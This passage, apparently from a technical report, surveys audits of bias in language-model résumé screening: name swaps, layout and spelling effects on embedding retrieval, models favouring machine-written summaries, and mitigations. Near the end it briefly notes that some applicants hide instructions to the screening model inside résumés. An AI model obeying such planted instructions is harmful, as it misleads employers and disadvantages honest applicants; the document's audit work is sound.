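A tester can separate the effect of a name from the effect of the group it suggests by swapping names within a group as well as between groups. Replacing Greg Dunn with Todd Dunn changes the name but not the suggested ethnicity or gender, while replacing Greg Dunn with Jamal Dunn also changes the suggested ethnicity. If the first swap changes as many decisions as the second, the suggested group may have little effect on the decisions.

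The comparison works only if the two kinds of swap are alike in other respects. If Greg and Todd are common names and the name from the other group is rare, the second swap also changes frequency. The names should match in frequency, in the age they suggest and in token count for the model under test. The surname, postal address and e-mail address should stay fixed, because a surname can suggest ethnicity and an address can suggest income. Webster built every e-mail address from the applicant's first and last names, so each swap changed the name in two places. An address such as "applicant417" avoids this and cannot keep the old name after a swap.

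Each group needs several names, because any single name may have its own quirks. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German and Turkish names, used ten for each combination of ethnicity and gender. It took first names from frequency lists for people born in 1985, to match the applicants' age, and gave the man and woman in each pair the same surname. As with résumés, a tester learns more from extra names than from repeated calls. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which used the names of 36 fictional company founders, therefore tested gender and origin effects across names instead of across individual calls.

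Even carefully matched names remain somewhat ambiguous, because a name can mix ancestry and class with other cultural cues (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). Webster cites evidence that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if it is common among that group's highly educated mothers. Replacing one name with another from the same group can therefore also change the suggested class or weaken the suggested ethnicity.

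#### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 résumés, gets a pass/fail decision on each, and then submits every résumé again in three ways.

| Second submission | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Same name | 4% |
| Another name from the same group | 9% |
| A name from another group | 11% |

Random variation accounts for 4 points. Swapping names within a group adds another 5, so the model responds to the particular name even when the suggested group stays the same. Swapping names between groups adds only 2 more. A tester who skipped the second row would have attributed 7 points to the group instead of 2.

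The 2-point difference here could also be due to chance, because detecting a difference between 9% and 11% with 80% power takes about 3,500 independent swaps of each kind.

But these rates count changes without regard to who benefits. Of the 110 decisions that changed between groups, suppose 80 favoured the first group and 30 the second. The first group's pass rate is then 5 points higher. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed decisions, checks whether such a split could be chance:

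(80 − 30)² / (80 + 30) = 22.7.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the tester can be confident that the model favours the first group, even though the two change rates hardly differ. If the 110 changes had split 55 to 55, the change rates would have been the same and neither group would have had an advantage. The tester needs to report both figures.

### Preferences among popular first names

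Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, measured several properties of first names at once. They gave models a sentence with a gap, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and two names, and asked which name fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular American boys' and girls' names of the 1980s and the 2010s. In half the rounds, the two names shared a gender but came from different decades, and in the other half they shared a decade but differed in gender. Five small open models each answered 60,000 questions at temperature 0.7, with the names in random order.

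The table shows how much each property added to the log-odds that a model would choose a name. A positive number means the property made the model more likely to choose the name.

| Model | Listed first | Male | Older | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 3.09 | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.36 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
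| Gemma 2 9B | 1.56 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The order of the names mattered most. The odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 times those of choosing the second in Llama and 22 times in Phi. All five models favoured female names and more popular ones, though popularity had little effect on Llama's choices. Four favoured older names. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that every model also favoured stereotypically white names, but in their regression Llama and Gemma leaned very slightly the other way. The paper gives no margins of error, and its description of the set-up lists smaller versions of Llama and Gemma than its results do.

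The preference for older names may come largely from the sentences. Several describe adults filing taxes, saving for retirement or attending a 20th high school reunion, and someone with a name from the 1980s fits these better than someone with a name from the 2010s. Picking the older name there is a reasonable inference. The same preference would be harder to defend on a résumé that already states the applicant's experience.

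Bhetwal and colleagues found no effect of token length. When they plotted the names by how often the models chose them, the average number of tokens stayed level, and they left token length out of the regression. This is weaker evidence than a matched comparison. The 500 most popular names of a decade probably include few that tokenizers split into many pieces. More frequent names are also more likely to be a single token, and in Nayeem and Rafiei's data, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency nearly tripled the odds. The preference for popular names could therefore include some effect of tokenization. The result doesn't contradict An and Rudinger's, because An and Rudinger measured whether names produced different patterns of errors, while Bhetwal and colleagues measured which names the models chose.

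### Different summaries of the same résumé

When a system scores summaries instead of full résumés, a name could affect the score by changing the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,073 synthetic résumés for 232 job titles. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

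On average, the summaries barely differed between groups. Length varied by less than one token, and tone by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The factual sentences stayed largely accurate under every name. The differences were in the fourth sentence, and mostly in a minority of cases. When Llama assessed one applicant for a chief executive's job under an Asian woman's name, it mentioned the ability to direct staff and collaborate with the board. Under a Black man's name, it said the applicant had staff management and fiscal accountability. A classifier that rates how far a text presents someone as active and in charge gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

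To find out how often this happened, the researchers had each model summarise every résumé twice under the same name and set a threshold at the rating difference that only 5% of these repeats exceeded. When the name changed, the share above the threshold for each model's most affected pair of groups was 9.6% in Gemma, 8.8% in Llama and 7.5% in Qwen. In GPT-4o-mini it was 5.3%, hardly more than random variation would produce. For these pairs, the large differences favoured each group about equally often.

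#### Directional bias and symmetric instability

Nghiem and colleagues distinguish directional bias, a consistent advantage for one group, from symmetric instability, in which an applicant's result depends on the name but no group gains on average. An audit that compares only group averages will miss symmetric instability.

To look for both, they had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants' fit from 1 to 10. The input was the résumé, the whole summary, or only the summary's fourth sentence. The table gives results for 5,000 sets of eight summaries written by Gemma. A pair of names counts as a flip if the version with one name reaches a cut-off of 6 and the version with the other doesn't. If three of the eight versions pass, 3 × 5 = 15 of the 28 possible pairs are flips.

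| What the judge reads | Flips, GPT-4o-mini | Flips, Gemma | Scores 2+ points apart, GPT-4o-mini | Scores 2+ points apart, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When GPT-4o-mini read the résumé, it gave its highest average scores to Black and Hispanic women's names and its lowest to white and Asian men's. This directional bias was statistically significant but explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It disappeared when GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, while flips became more common. A likely reason is that almost all the summaries leave out the applicant's name, so the model could react only to the wording.

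Few employers would judge applicants by a single sentence. The whole summary caused about as much disagreement as the résumé, except in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most. In those cases, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the whole summary differed by 2 points or more in 15.2% of sets, compared with 7.2% for the résumé.

Some of the flips are random variation. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large difference in wording, two summaries under the same name also differed by an unusually large amount. Changing the name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable, and an employer could find many of these by running the software twice on the same unchanged résumé.

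The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the group a name suggests from the effect of the name itself, because its baseline repeats the same name instead of using another name from the same group. Nghiem and colleagues report that large differences were usually less common between a man's and a woman's name from one ethnic group than between names from different groups, and that a difference in name length had no effect. They conclude that the suggested group matters and the form of the name doesn't. But they gave everyone in an ethnic group the same surname (Schwartz, Washington, Vazquez or Yang), so swaps within a group changed only the first name, while swaps between groups changed the surname too. This could also explain why large differences were usually more common between groups.

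### Which groups gain

Early audits mostly found the same disadvantages seen in human hiring. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) had five models write more than two million e-mails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompts gave a first name and sometimes a role and a level of qualification, but no résumé. Acceptance rates for the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models.

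Later models often favour Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.12 points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, as the models in Rozado's study did. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference in five models that read Japanese résumés.

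In Llama 3.1 8B, the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%, although the average advantage for Black names was only 3.01 points. That average implies that about 2,180 of the changes favoured the Black name and about 1,460, or two in five, favoured the white one. Gao and colleagues didn't swap names within a group or repeat any prompts unchanged, so their data can't be used to determine how many changes came from the suggested race, the particular name or chance.

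#### Stated race, gender and disability

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used synthetic résumés that omitted names and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in a block of personal information. For each of 177 occupations, 29 models made 400 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. A regression separated the weight of the qualifications from that of the personal information.

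Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The 20 models that had been through it selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In a choice between two otherwise equal candidates, these ratios correspond to women being chosen about 53 times in 100, Black candidates 52 times and disabled candidates 48 times. Wang and colleagues equate the advantage for women with roughly a year of extra education and that for Black candidates with eight months.

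They also compared ten post-trained models with versions trained only to predict text. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Much of this increase came from the models becoming more responsive to the résumés overall. The earlier versions hardly responded to anything in them, and post-training also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank.

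The comparison identifies post-training as the cause but doesn't show which part of it is responsible. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training examples neglect disability. Of the 110,295 safety examples used for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, 4.6% mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argue for equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender. This fits the pattern, but nobody has yet retrained the model with more such examples to see whether the penalty shrinks.

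### Why audits disagree

Other recent audits find little effect from names. *Minimal But Conditional* reports very small race and gender effects in three models, even with weaker candidates, casual prompts and mentions of cultural fit. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Roy and colleagues found no significant link between Indian surname categories and scores.

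The studies disagree partly because they report results in different units. A 13% advantage, 53 wins in 100 and a small fraction of a point on a rating scale can all describe the same slight preference. Rozado argues that a preference that hardly shows in ratings can still decide a forced choice. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings were slightly higher for Black names, the same direction as in the audits that report an advantage.

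The gap between groups also depends on how close the decision is. When An and colleagues described candidates as highly qualified, Mistral 7B accepted 98.5% of both white men and white women. When candidates were described as unqualified, it accepted fewer than 1% of either group. When they were described as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of the men and 42.9% of the women. An audit with only strong candidates would not have shown this gender gap.

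How a study signals group membership may explain more of the disagreement than either of these. Wang and colleagues state race and gender outright, while most other audits leave the model to infer them from a name. A model may miss a weak hint, which would shrink the effect. It may also respond differently when the group is stated outright. Vohra and Ravikiran cite earlier work in which models responded more favorably to explicit mentions of a group than to indirect signs, and the open-weight model in *Minimal But Conditional* reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

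Indirect signs of gender can reverse the result. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removed names from résumés but left subtler social and cultural markers. When models scored and shortlisted the résumés, those with male markers ranked 0.79 to 1.15 places above those with female markers in all four ethnic groups. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states the general point in its title.

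Stating the group avoids the problem of rare or split names, but a model could still respond to the wording rather than the group. The personal information block contains either "White" or "Black or African American", and the length or familiarity of these phrases could affect the model's choice. A test for this would be to reword the statement, for example from "female" to "woman", and count how many choices change, just as one would swap names within a group.

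The audits differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't show which difference matters. A direct test would use the same résumés, models and forced choices, and vary only whether the candidate's group is stated directly or suggested by a name or a cultural marker. Using several names and wordings for each group would also show how much of the effect comes from the group and how much from the particular name or wording.

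## Layout, spelling and wording

Replacing the line breaks in a résumé with spaces can remove it from a shortlist, even though every word stays the same. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this for embedding retrieval, the early stage at which software keeps only the résumés closest to the job posting. The paper, a revision of one that Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant released in January 2025, is mainly about names. The researchers added changes to layout and spelling for comparison and expected them to matter little, because embedding models learn from untidy web text.

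The experiment used 154 job postings from LinkedIn and four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. A language model wrote 525 résumés for 22 professions, and another 1,175 came from a public collection covering 24 fields. To imitate typing errors, the researchers replaced ten random characters in each résumé with characters from neighbouring keys. To change the layout, they replaced every line break with a space.

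### Dropping out of the top five

The numbers in an embedding define an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so only their direction affects the similarity. With lists of two numbers, a posting at (3, 4) and a résumé at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

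The software ranks the résumés by similarity to the posting and passes on the top n. Seshadri and colleagues then measure what they call exclusion:

exclusion = (résumés from the original top n that rank below n after the change) / n.

In the invented example below, the employer keeps five résumés. The next three have similarities of 0.699, 0.697 and 0.694. Each résumé loses its line breaks in turn, while the others stay unchanged.

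| Original place | Similarity before | Similarity without line breaks | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.708 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.698 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.706 | 0.695 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.703 | 0.692 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.701 | 0.704 | 4 |

Three of the five candidates drop out, so exclusion is 60%, although no similarity score changed by more than 0.014. Their scores are so close that changes this small reorder them.

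With Mistral's model, removing the line breaks excluded 72.76% of the top five, and the effect was smaller with the other models. Across all four models and lists of 5, 10 and 100, exclusion averaged 27.98% for the résumés written by a language model and 15.35% for those from the public collection. The researchers think the first group was affected more because its formatting was more structured. Typing errors usually had a smaller effect than removing line breaks.

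Changing the name had a larger effect than either in most cases. Swapping names between groups excluded an average of 45.75% of the top five. But swapping names within a group excluded about as many résumés, when the names were matched for how common they are in a large collection of training text. Most of the apparent effect of race or gender in these figures may therefore come from changing the name at all.

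In the same study, Seshadri and colleagues had six language models summarise the résumés and compared the summaries on five properties, such as reading ease and tone. Differences between racial groups were statistically significant in up to 20% of tests, and differences between men and women in up to 3%. Because the 20% is a share of tests, and a significant difference could favour either group, it does not support the claim in their discussion that the summaries portray 20% of candidates less favourably.

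### One changed résumé or a changed pool

Whether a changed résumé is excluded from the top five depends partly on whether the competing résumés are changed too. With Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's excluded 63.28% of the top five, and the reverse change excluded 27.93%. These figures imply that each changed résumé competed with unchanged ones. If every résumé in the pool had changed at once, the two percentages would be equal, because each top five would be missing the same number of résumés from the other.

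It also shows that this model disadvantages applicants with women's names, in addition to reacting to new names in general. The other three models instead excluded more résumés when a man's name replaced a woman's. They also excluded more when a Black name replaced a white one.

The 72.76% for line breaks needs the same care, because it describes an applicant whose file loses its line breaks while other applicants' files keep theirs. This can easily happen, since applicants use different templates and file formats. If an employer's software strips the line breaks from every résumé, the ranking may change far less. Suppose that removing line breaks lowers every similarity by 0.02. In the example above, changing one résumé at a time would exclude four of the five, but changing the whole pool would exclude nobody, because the order would stay the same. An employer can check the effect by ranking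 the whole pool with and without line breaks.

### Converted files and newer tests

The four embedding models date from 2023 and 2024, so the line-break test needs repeating on current ones. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) covers a different surface feature, the masculine and feminine forms of words, in five languages. It found that the small version of Arctic Embed, with 33 million parameters, matched a 278-million-parameter version of E5 on short search queries and beat it on longer hiring briefs, despite scoring low on a general multilingual benchmark. If general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model retrieves résumés, employers probably can't rely on them to judge how it handles damaged ones.

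Damage to layout and labels probably matters more than small typing errors. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), which didn't use résumés, measured how strongly embeddings register the name of a document's author. Changing capitals, punctuation or accents typically changed the strength of this signal by less than 12%. Moving the name or deleting the label "Author:" changed it by up to 21.8%, and whether the signal became stronger or weaker depended on the model and the language. This fits the finding that lost line breaks did more harm than typing errors, because line breaks separate a heading from the text below it and one job from the next.

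Converting a PDF to plain text can cause both kinds of damage. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) converted résumés from 24 job categories and found notable formatting faults in many of them. The researchers repaired the faults by hand and kept the five résumés per category that changed least, all at least 97% similar in meaning to the unrepaired text. That makes sense in a test of gender bias, but an employer's software has to rank the unrepaired text.

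Two versions of a résumé that are 97% similar may also differ considerably in how well they match a posting. If the 97% is a cosine similarity, the two versions are about 14 degrees apart, and a résumé with a similarity of 0.70 to the posting could end up anywhere from 0.51 to 0.85, depending on the direction of the change. Those are the extremes, but in the top five above, a shift of 0.02 was enough to exclude most candidates.

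Layout still matters once a language model reads the text. Chen and Xiao broke down the decisions that Qwen2.5 7B changed when a résumé's presentation changed and its facts stayed the same:

| Change in presentation | Pairwise decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Simulated extraction errors and reordered lines | 47.2% |
| Prose polished by AI | 40.4% |
| Bullet points turned into paragraphs | 38.0% |
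| Redundant summary sentences | 25.2% |

These rates are high partly because the model was nearly guessing, scoring the stronger candidate higher in only 55.5% of pairs. In a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified by design, and a move from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a changed decision. Chen and Xiao give no rate for scoring an unchanged résumé twice, so random variation may account for some of the changes. The order of the four rows is a reasonable guide to what an employer should test first, though Chen and Xiao don't expect it to hold for every model.

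Models trained for conversation are trained with special markers around the user's message, which here is the employer's prompt. Software that runs an open model can leave these markers out. Chen and Xiao tested three models with and without them.

| Model | Stronger candidate scored higher, without markers | With markers | Decisions changed by presentation, without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
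| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.1% | 55.1% | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.7% | 57.6% | 36.3% | 45.6% |

Without the markers, the two smaller models did worse than chance, probably because they often gave both candidates the same score, which counts as a failure. With the markers, Gemma became more accurate but less stable. Fewer ties would explain both changes, since a model that scores everyone the same has few decisions to reverse.

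### Résumés that a language model wrote

Applicants increasingly have a language model write or polish their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether models favour their own writing. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written on a résumé-building website before generative AI was common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had nine models each write a new summary based on the rest. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one and picked the stronger.

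The researchers gave the judging model only the two summaries, with no job posting or other part of the résumé, and randomised their order. They also asked for summaries of 32 to 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human-written ones, so that length would have little effect.

Xu and colleagues report the bias as the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. The model had to choose one of the two, so a gap of 82 points means it chose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The table shows six of the nine models.

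| Model | Gap | Gap after controls for quality | Own summary chosen, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 points | 81.9 points | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | 49% |

A model may choose its own summaries because they are better written than most applicants' summaries, which wouldn't be bias. Two checks tried to rule this out. The first, a regression, held constant each summary's length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, but it couldn't control for aspects of quality it didn't measure. In the second, 18 people who didn't know the source of the summaries judged 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where people had judged the human-written one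 better. This is more convincing evidence than the regression, though only three people rated each kind of comparison.

The summaries may also have differed in content. The models wrote theirs from the whole résumé, so they could mention facts that the applicant had left out, and at least one human summary was only three words long. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the models polished the existing summary. After controls, the gap for the three GPT models was 49 to 63 points, down from 67 to 82, and the gap for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 79 to 69. Some of the original preference thus probably came from the added content, but most of it remained. (Xu and colleagues had given a range of 68% to 92% in an earlier two-page abstract.)

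#### Its own writing or any model's writing

"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it chose DeepSeek's about 70% of the time, and 59% after controls. Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference between its own summaries and those of the other two models. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own, choosing them 56% to 58% of the time after controls. When quality was measured by human judgments, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model. Results were more mixed in the polishing experiment, where Llama also favoured its own text over GPT-4o's.

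Much of the advantage over human-written summaries may therefore come from a general preference for machine-written prose. If so, an applicant would benefit from using any capable model and would gain little more by guessing which one the employer uses. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because every pair included a summary by the judging model. Having GPT-4o choose between human summaries and DeepSeek's would test this directly.

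#### The effect on shortlists

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. Every round had five candidates, each with a human-written and a model-written version of their résumé, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged across three models, the gap in favour of model-written résumés ranged from 23 to 60 points, depending on the occupation. It was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in jobs related to cars and agriculture.

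The paper reports that applicants who used the model were "23% to 60% more likely" to reach the shortlist, which understates the result. If the gap refers to shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means model-written résumés took 3.2 places and human-written ones 0.8, a ratio of four to one. A 23-point gap means a ratio of 1.6 to one.

The design probably exaggerates the effect, however. The pool contained both versions of each candidate, so a model that avoids shortlisting the same career twice has to choose between two versions that differ only in style. In an ordinary pool, candidates also differ in experience. A more realistic simulation would give each candidate one version at random and vary how much candidates differ in merit.

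### Gender in generated résumés

A model that writes résumés can also put signs of gender into them that remain after names and pronouns are deleted. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, had six models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers assigned a gender at random in each prompt and later removed direct references to gender from the résumés. A classifier could still identify the assigned gender with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing if half the résumés were for women.

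A screening model could detect the same signs without using them to score candidates. The average gap in screening scores between men and women across all occupations was close to zero, but women were disadvantaged in some male-dominated occupations and favoured in some female-dominated ones. An audit that pools occupations can miss these gaps because they cancel out. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate from résumé writing to screening and also affect the salaries that models recommend.

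The results varied with the model and with whether the prompt stated the gender or implied it through a name, much as they do in audits of screening alone. Giving the writing model more specific details of education and experience left it less to invent and reduced some of the differences in the text. A prompt that includes an applicant's full work history leaves less room for stereotypes than one that gives only a job title and a gender.

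In an experiment described in Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, researchers had ChatGPT write almost 17,300 résumés per gender for 54 occupations, using 16 women's and 16 men's names. The women in these résumés were younger and less experienced than the men, and ChatGPT then scored the women's résumés lower. Those scores may fairly reflect the difference in experience, but the unfairness arose earlier, when women's names led ChatGPT to invent shorter careers. Age mattered separately, since young men's résumés scored lower than young women's.

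### Languages, hobbies and volunteering

Human-written résumés contain similar clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested them in Singapore with 100 base résumés, each for a different job posting. The researchers added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Each base résumé had five versions for each of the eight groups, for a total of 4,000 résumés that differed from their base only in the added section.

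Models could infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, 18 models scored at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. Languages alone were nearly enough to identify ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.130 without any of the added details and about 0.97 with only languages. Inferring gender took several weaker clues. The score was 0.474 with languages only, 0.774 once activities were added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. People who read the same résumés did about as well.

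In the first hiring test, each résumé competed with its own base version, in both orders and with ties allowed. Chinese men ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.32 among the eight groups, and Indian candidates ranked lowest, at about 6.6. In the second test, models scored each résumé separately, and Malay women ranked last. The gap between the best and worst groups was small in both tests, at 6 to 7 percentage points. But the models agreed moderately to strongly on the order of the groups, so an applicant might face the same disadvantage at many employers.

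The second test also compared the models with a strict ideal in which all 41 versions for a job get the same score. On average, a group reached the top score about 30% of the time. A difference of one point out of 100 is enough to miss the ideal, so this figure reflects how finely the models grade more than how unfairly they treat anyone. The comparison between groups is more informative.

Seshadri and colleagues found a related effect in retrieval. They had a language model add awards, mentoring and club memberships to suit each applicant's race and gender. The version for "Latoya Williams" included Black Girls Code and a Black students' association, and the one for "Heather Williams" included Girls Who Code and a women's business society. Exclusion was 16.41 points higher when they changed both the name and these details from white to Black than when they changed only the name. For changes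 from Black to white, the increase was only 2.90 points. The model wrote new activities for each group, so some of this difference could come from how relevant the activities were to the job.

### When style counts as merit

The main objection to reading the Singapore results as bias is again that the details may be relevant to the job. Belonging to a robotics club may indicate technical interests, and Mandarin is useful in a city where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. The researchers had excluded postings that required a particular language. The groups also ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which is hard to explain if the models were rewarding useful hobbies. When language was the only difference, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested, but the models could have been treating Mandarin as useful in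 most jobs in Singapore.

Whether typing errors should count against a candidate depends on the job. Ten typing errors are no evidence of how well a backend engineer writes SQL, but they are relevant for a proofreader. An employer can decide such cases by asking three questions.

1. *Could the posting state the requirement, with a reason that comes from the work?* "Speaks Mandarin, to answer customers' calls" passes. "Has a polished style" for a warehouse job doesn't. If the employer needs Mandarin and the posting doesn't mention it, the posting should change, so that every applicant who speaks it knows to say so.
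2. *Does the résumé give evidence of the skill?* Clear prose is weak evidence that an applicant writes clearly if a language model may have written it, and a short supervised writing task would be better. A designer's page layout is evidence of skill, but a model that receives only the extracted text can't see it. Missing line breaks in that text reflect the file conversion.
3. *Does the model's preference follow the requirement?* The tester shows the model the same two résumés under two postings that differ only in whether they ask for the skill.

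For the third question, suppose a model compares two résumés that are identical except that one has ten typing errors. It chooses the clean copy 80% of the time when the posting asks for accurate written English and 65% when it doesn't, which is 30 and 15 points above an even split. Half of the preference in the first case is therefore unrelated to the stated requirement, and all of the preference in the second is a surface effect.

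Languages allow a sharper version of the test, because the preference should reverse when the required language changes. The tester writes two copies of a résumé, one listing Mandarin and the other Tamil. The Mandarin copy should win when the posting requires Mandarin, lose when it requires Tamil, and win about half the time when it requires neither. If the Mandarin copy wins even when the posting requires Tamil, the model isn't treating the languages as qualifications. If the only unexpected result is that the Mandarin copy wins when the posting requires neither, the model may be filling a gap in the posting with an assumption about which language is useful. The employer can then add a sentence saying that no other language is relevant and run the test again.

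These questions assume that the employer states its needs honestly. An employer could write a requirement to fit a preference it already had, and that requirement would easily pass the third test. Someone who knows the work therefore has to answer the first question before seeing how the model ranks anyone. Applicants can be dishonest too. Some try to manipulate the screening by hiding instructions to the model in their résumés, which is never a sign of merit.

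## Reducing the effects: relabelling, reordering, masking and retraining

Shuffling a list of résumés is easy, but retraining a model requires thousands of past hiring decisions and access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most remedies address labels and order but don't change the effect of names, so an employer usually needs more than one.

### Random labels and random order

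For each prompt, the software can randomise the order of the résumés and, separately, the letters assigned to them. If one random draw set both, the first résumé would always be labelled "A". Random order stops alphabetical listing from favouring the same people at every employer, and stops retrieval order from giving the best places to candidates whom the embeddings already favoured.

Shuffling the candidates leaves the bias as strong as before. Yin and colleagues point out that it only randomises who benefits. If a model picks the first of two equal candidates 63.5% of the time, it will still do so after shuffling, and a strong candidate listed in a bad position can still lose to a weaker one.

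### Counterbalancing and averaging

An employer can show the model each pair of candidates in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same candidate both times, treating any other result as a tie. This removes the advantage of position from the decision, even when the favoured position depends on the candidates' quality, because each candidate appears once in each position. If labels also affect the choice, each pair must be shown four times to cover both orders with both label assignments.

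Running each comparison in both orders produces only ties if the model always picks the first candidate. The employer then pays twice as much and still has no ranking, so someone has to decide by another criterion, by lottery or by reading the résumés.

For a list of fifteen, the software can rotate the order by one place at a time. After fifteen prompts, every résumé has appeared once in every place and, if the letters always run from "A" in first place, once under every letter. A model that repeats the input order would then give everyone an average rank of 8. But rotation keeps almost the same neighbours next to each résumé, so if following a stronger candidate lowers Dunn's rank, it does so in nearly every prompt. Using a new random order for each prompt avoids this, but each résumé then appears in each place only roughly equally often.

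Rozado recommends averaging results over several random candidate orders before any final automated decision. Du and Liu describe earlier work in which this substantially improved recommendations based on short texts, but they consider it computationally demanding for résumés. The table uses the same document lengths as the earlier comparison of formats.

| Method for fifteen résumés | Model calls | Input tokens |
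|---|---|---|
| One shuffled list | 1 | 18,562 |
| Each résumé by itself | 15 | 23,490 |
| The list in fifteen rotations | 15 | 278,430 |
| Every pair in both orders | 210 | 583,800 |
| Every pair in both orders, with both labellings | 420 | 1,167,600 |

Yin and colleagues also suggest using the order effect as a signal. A strong preference for the first candidate would suggest that both are good, and a strong preference for the second that both are weaker. This is unsafe because the quality level at which the preference switches varies too much between models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose the second candidate 77% of the time when both candidates were in the second-best of four tiers. It would be better to have a person review every pair whose winner changes with the order.

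### Repeated sampling at a higher temperature

The repeated sampling that Yin and colleagues propose can break some of these ties, but it takes many calls. In the earlier logit example, Dunn wins 53.6% of the time at temperature 1. Detecting this preference with 80% power takes about 460 calls, half in each order. Doing the same for all 105 pairs in a list of fifteen candidates would take about 48,000 calls.

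If the software can read the token probabilities, two calls are enough, one in each order. Sampling is therefore useful mainly for closed models, and some of those, such as o4-mini, don't let the user set the temperature. A preference that takes 460 calls to detect is a poor reason to reject anyone, since it could come from wording as easily as from merit.

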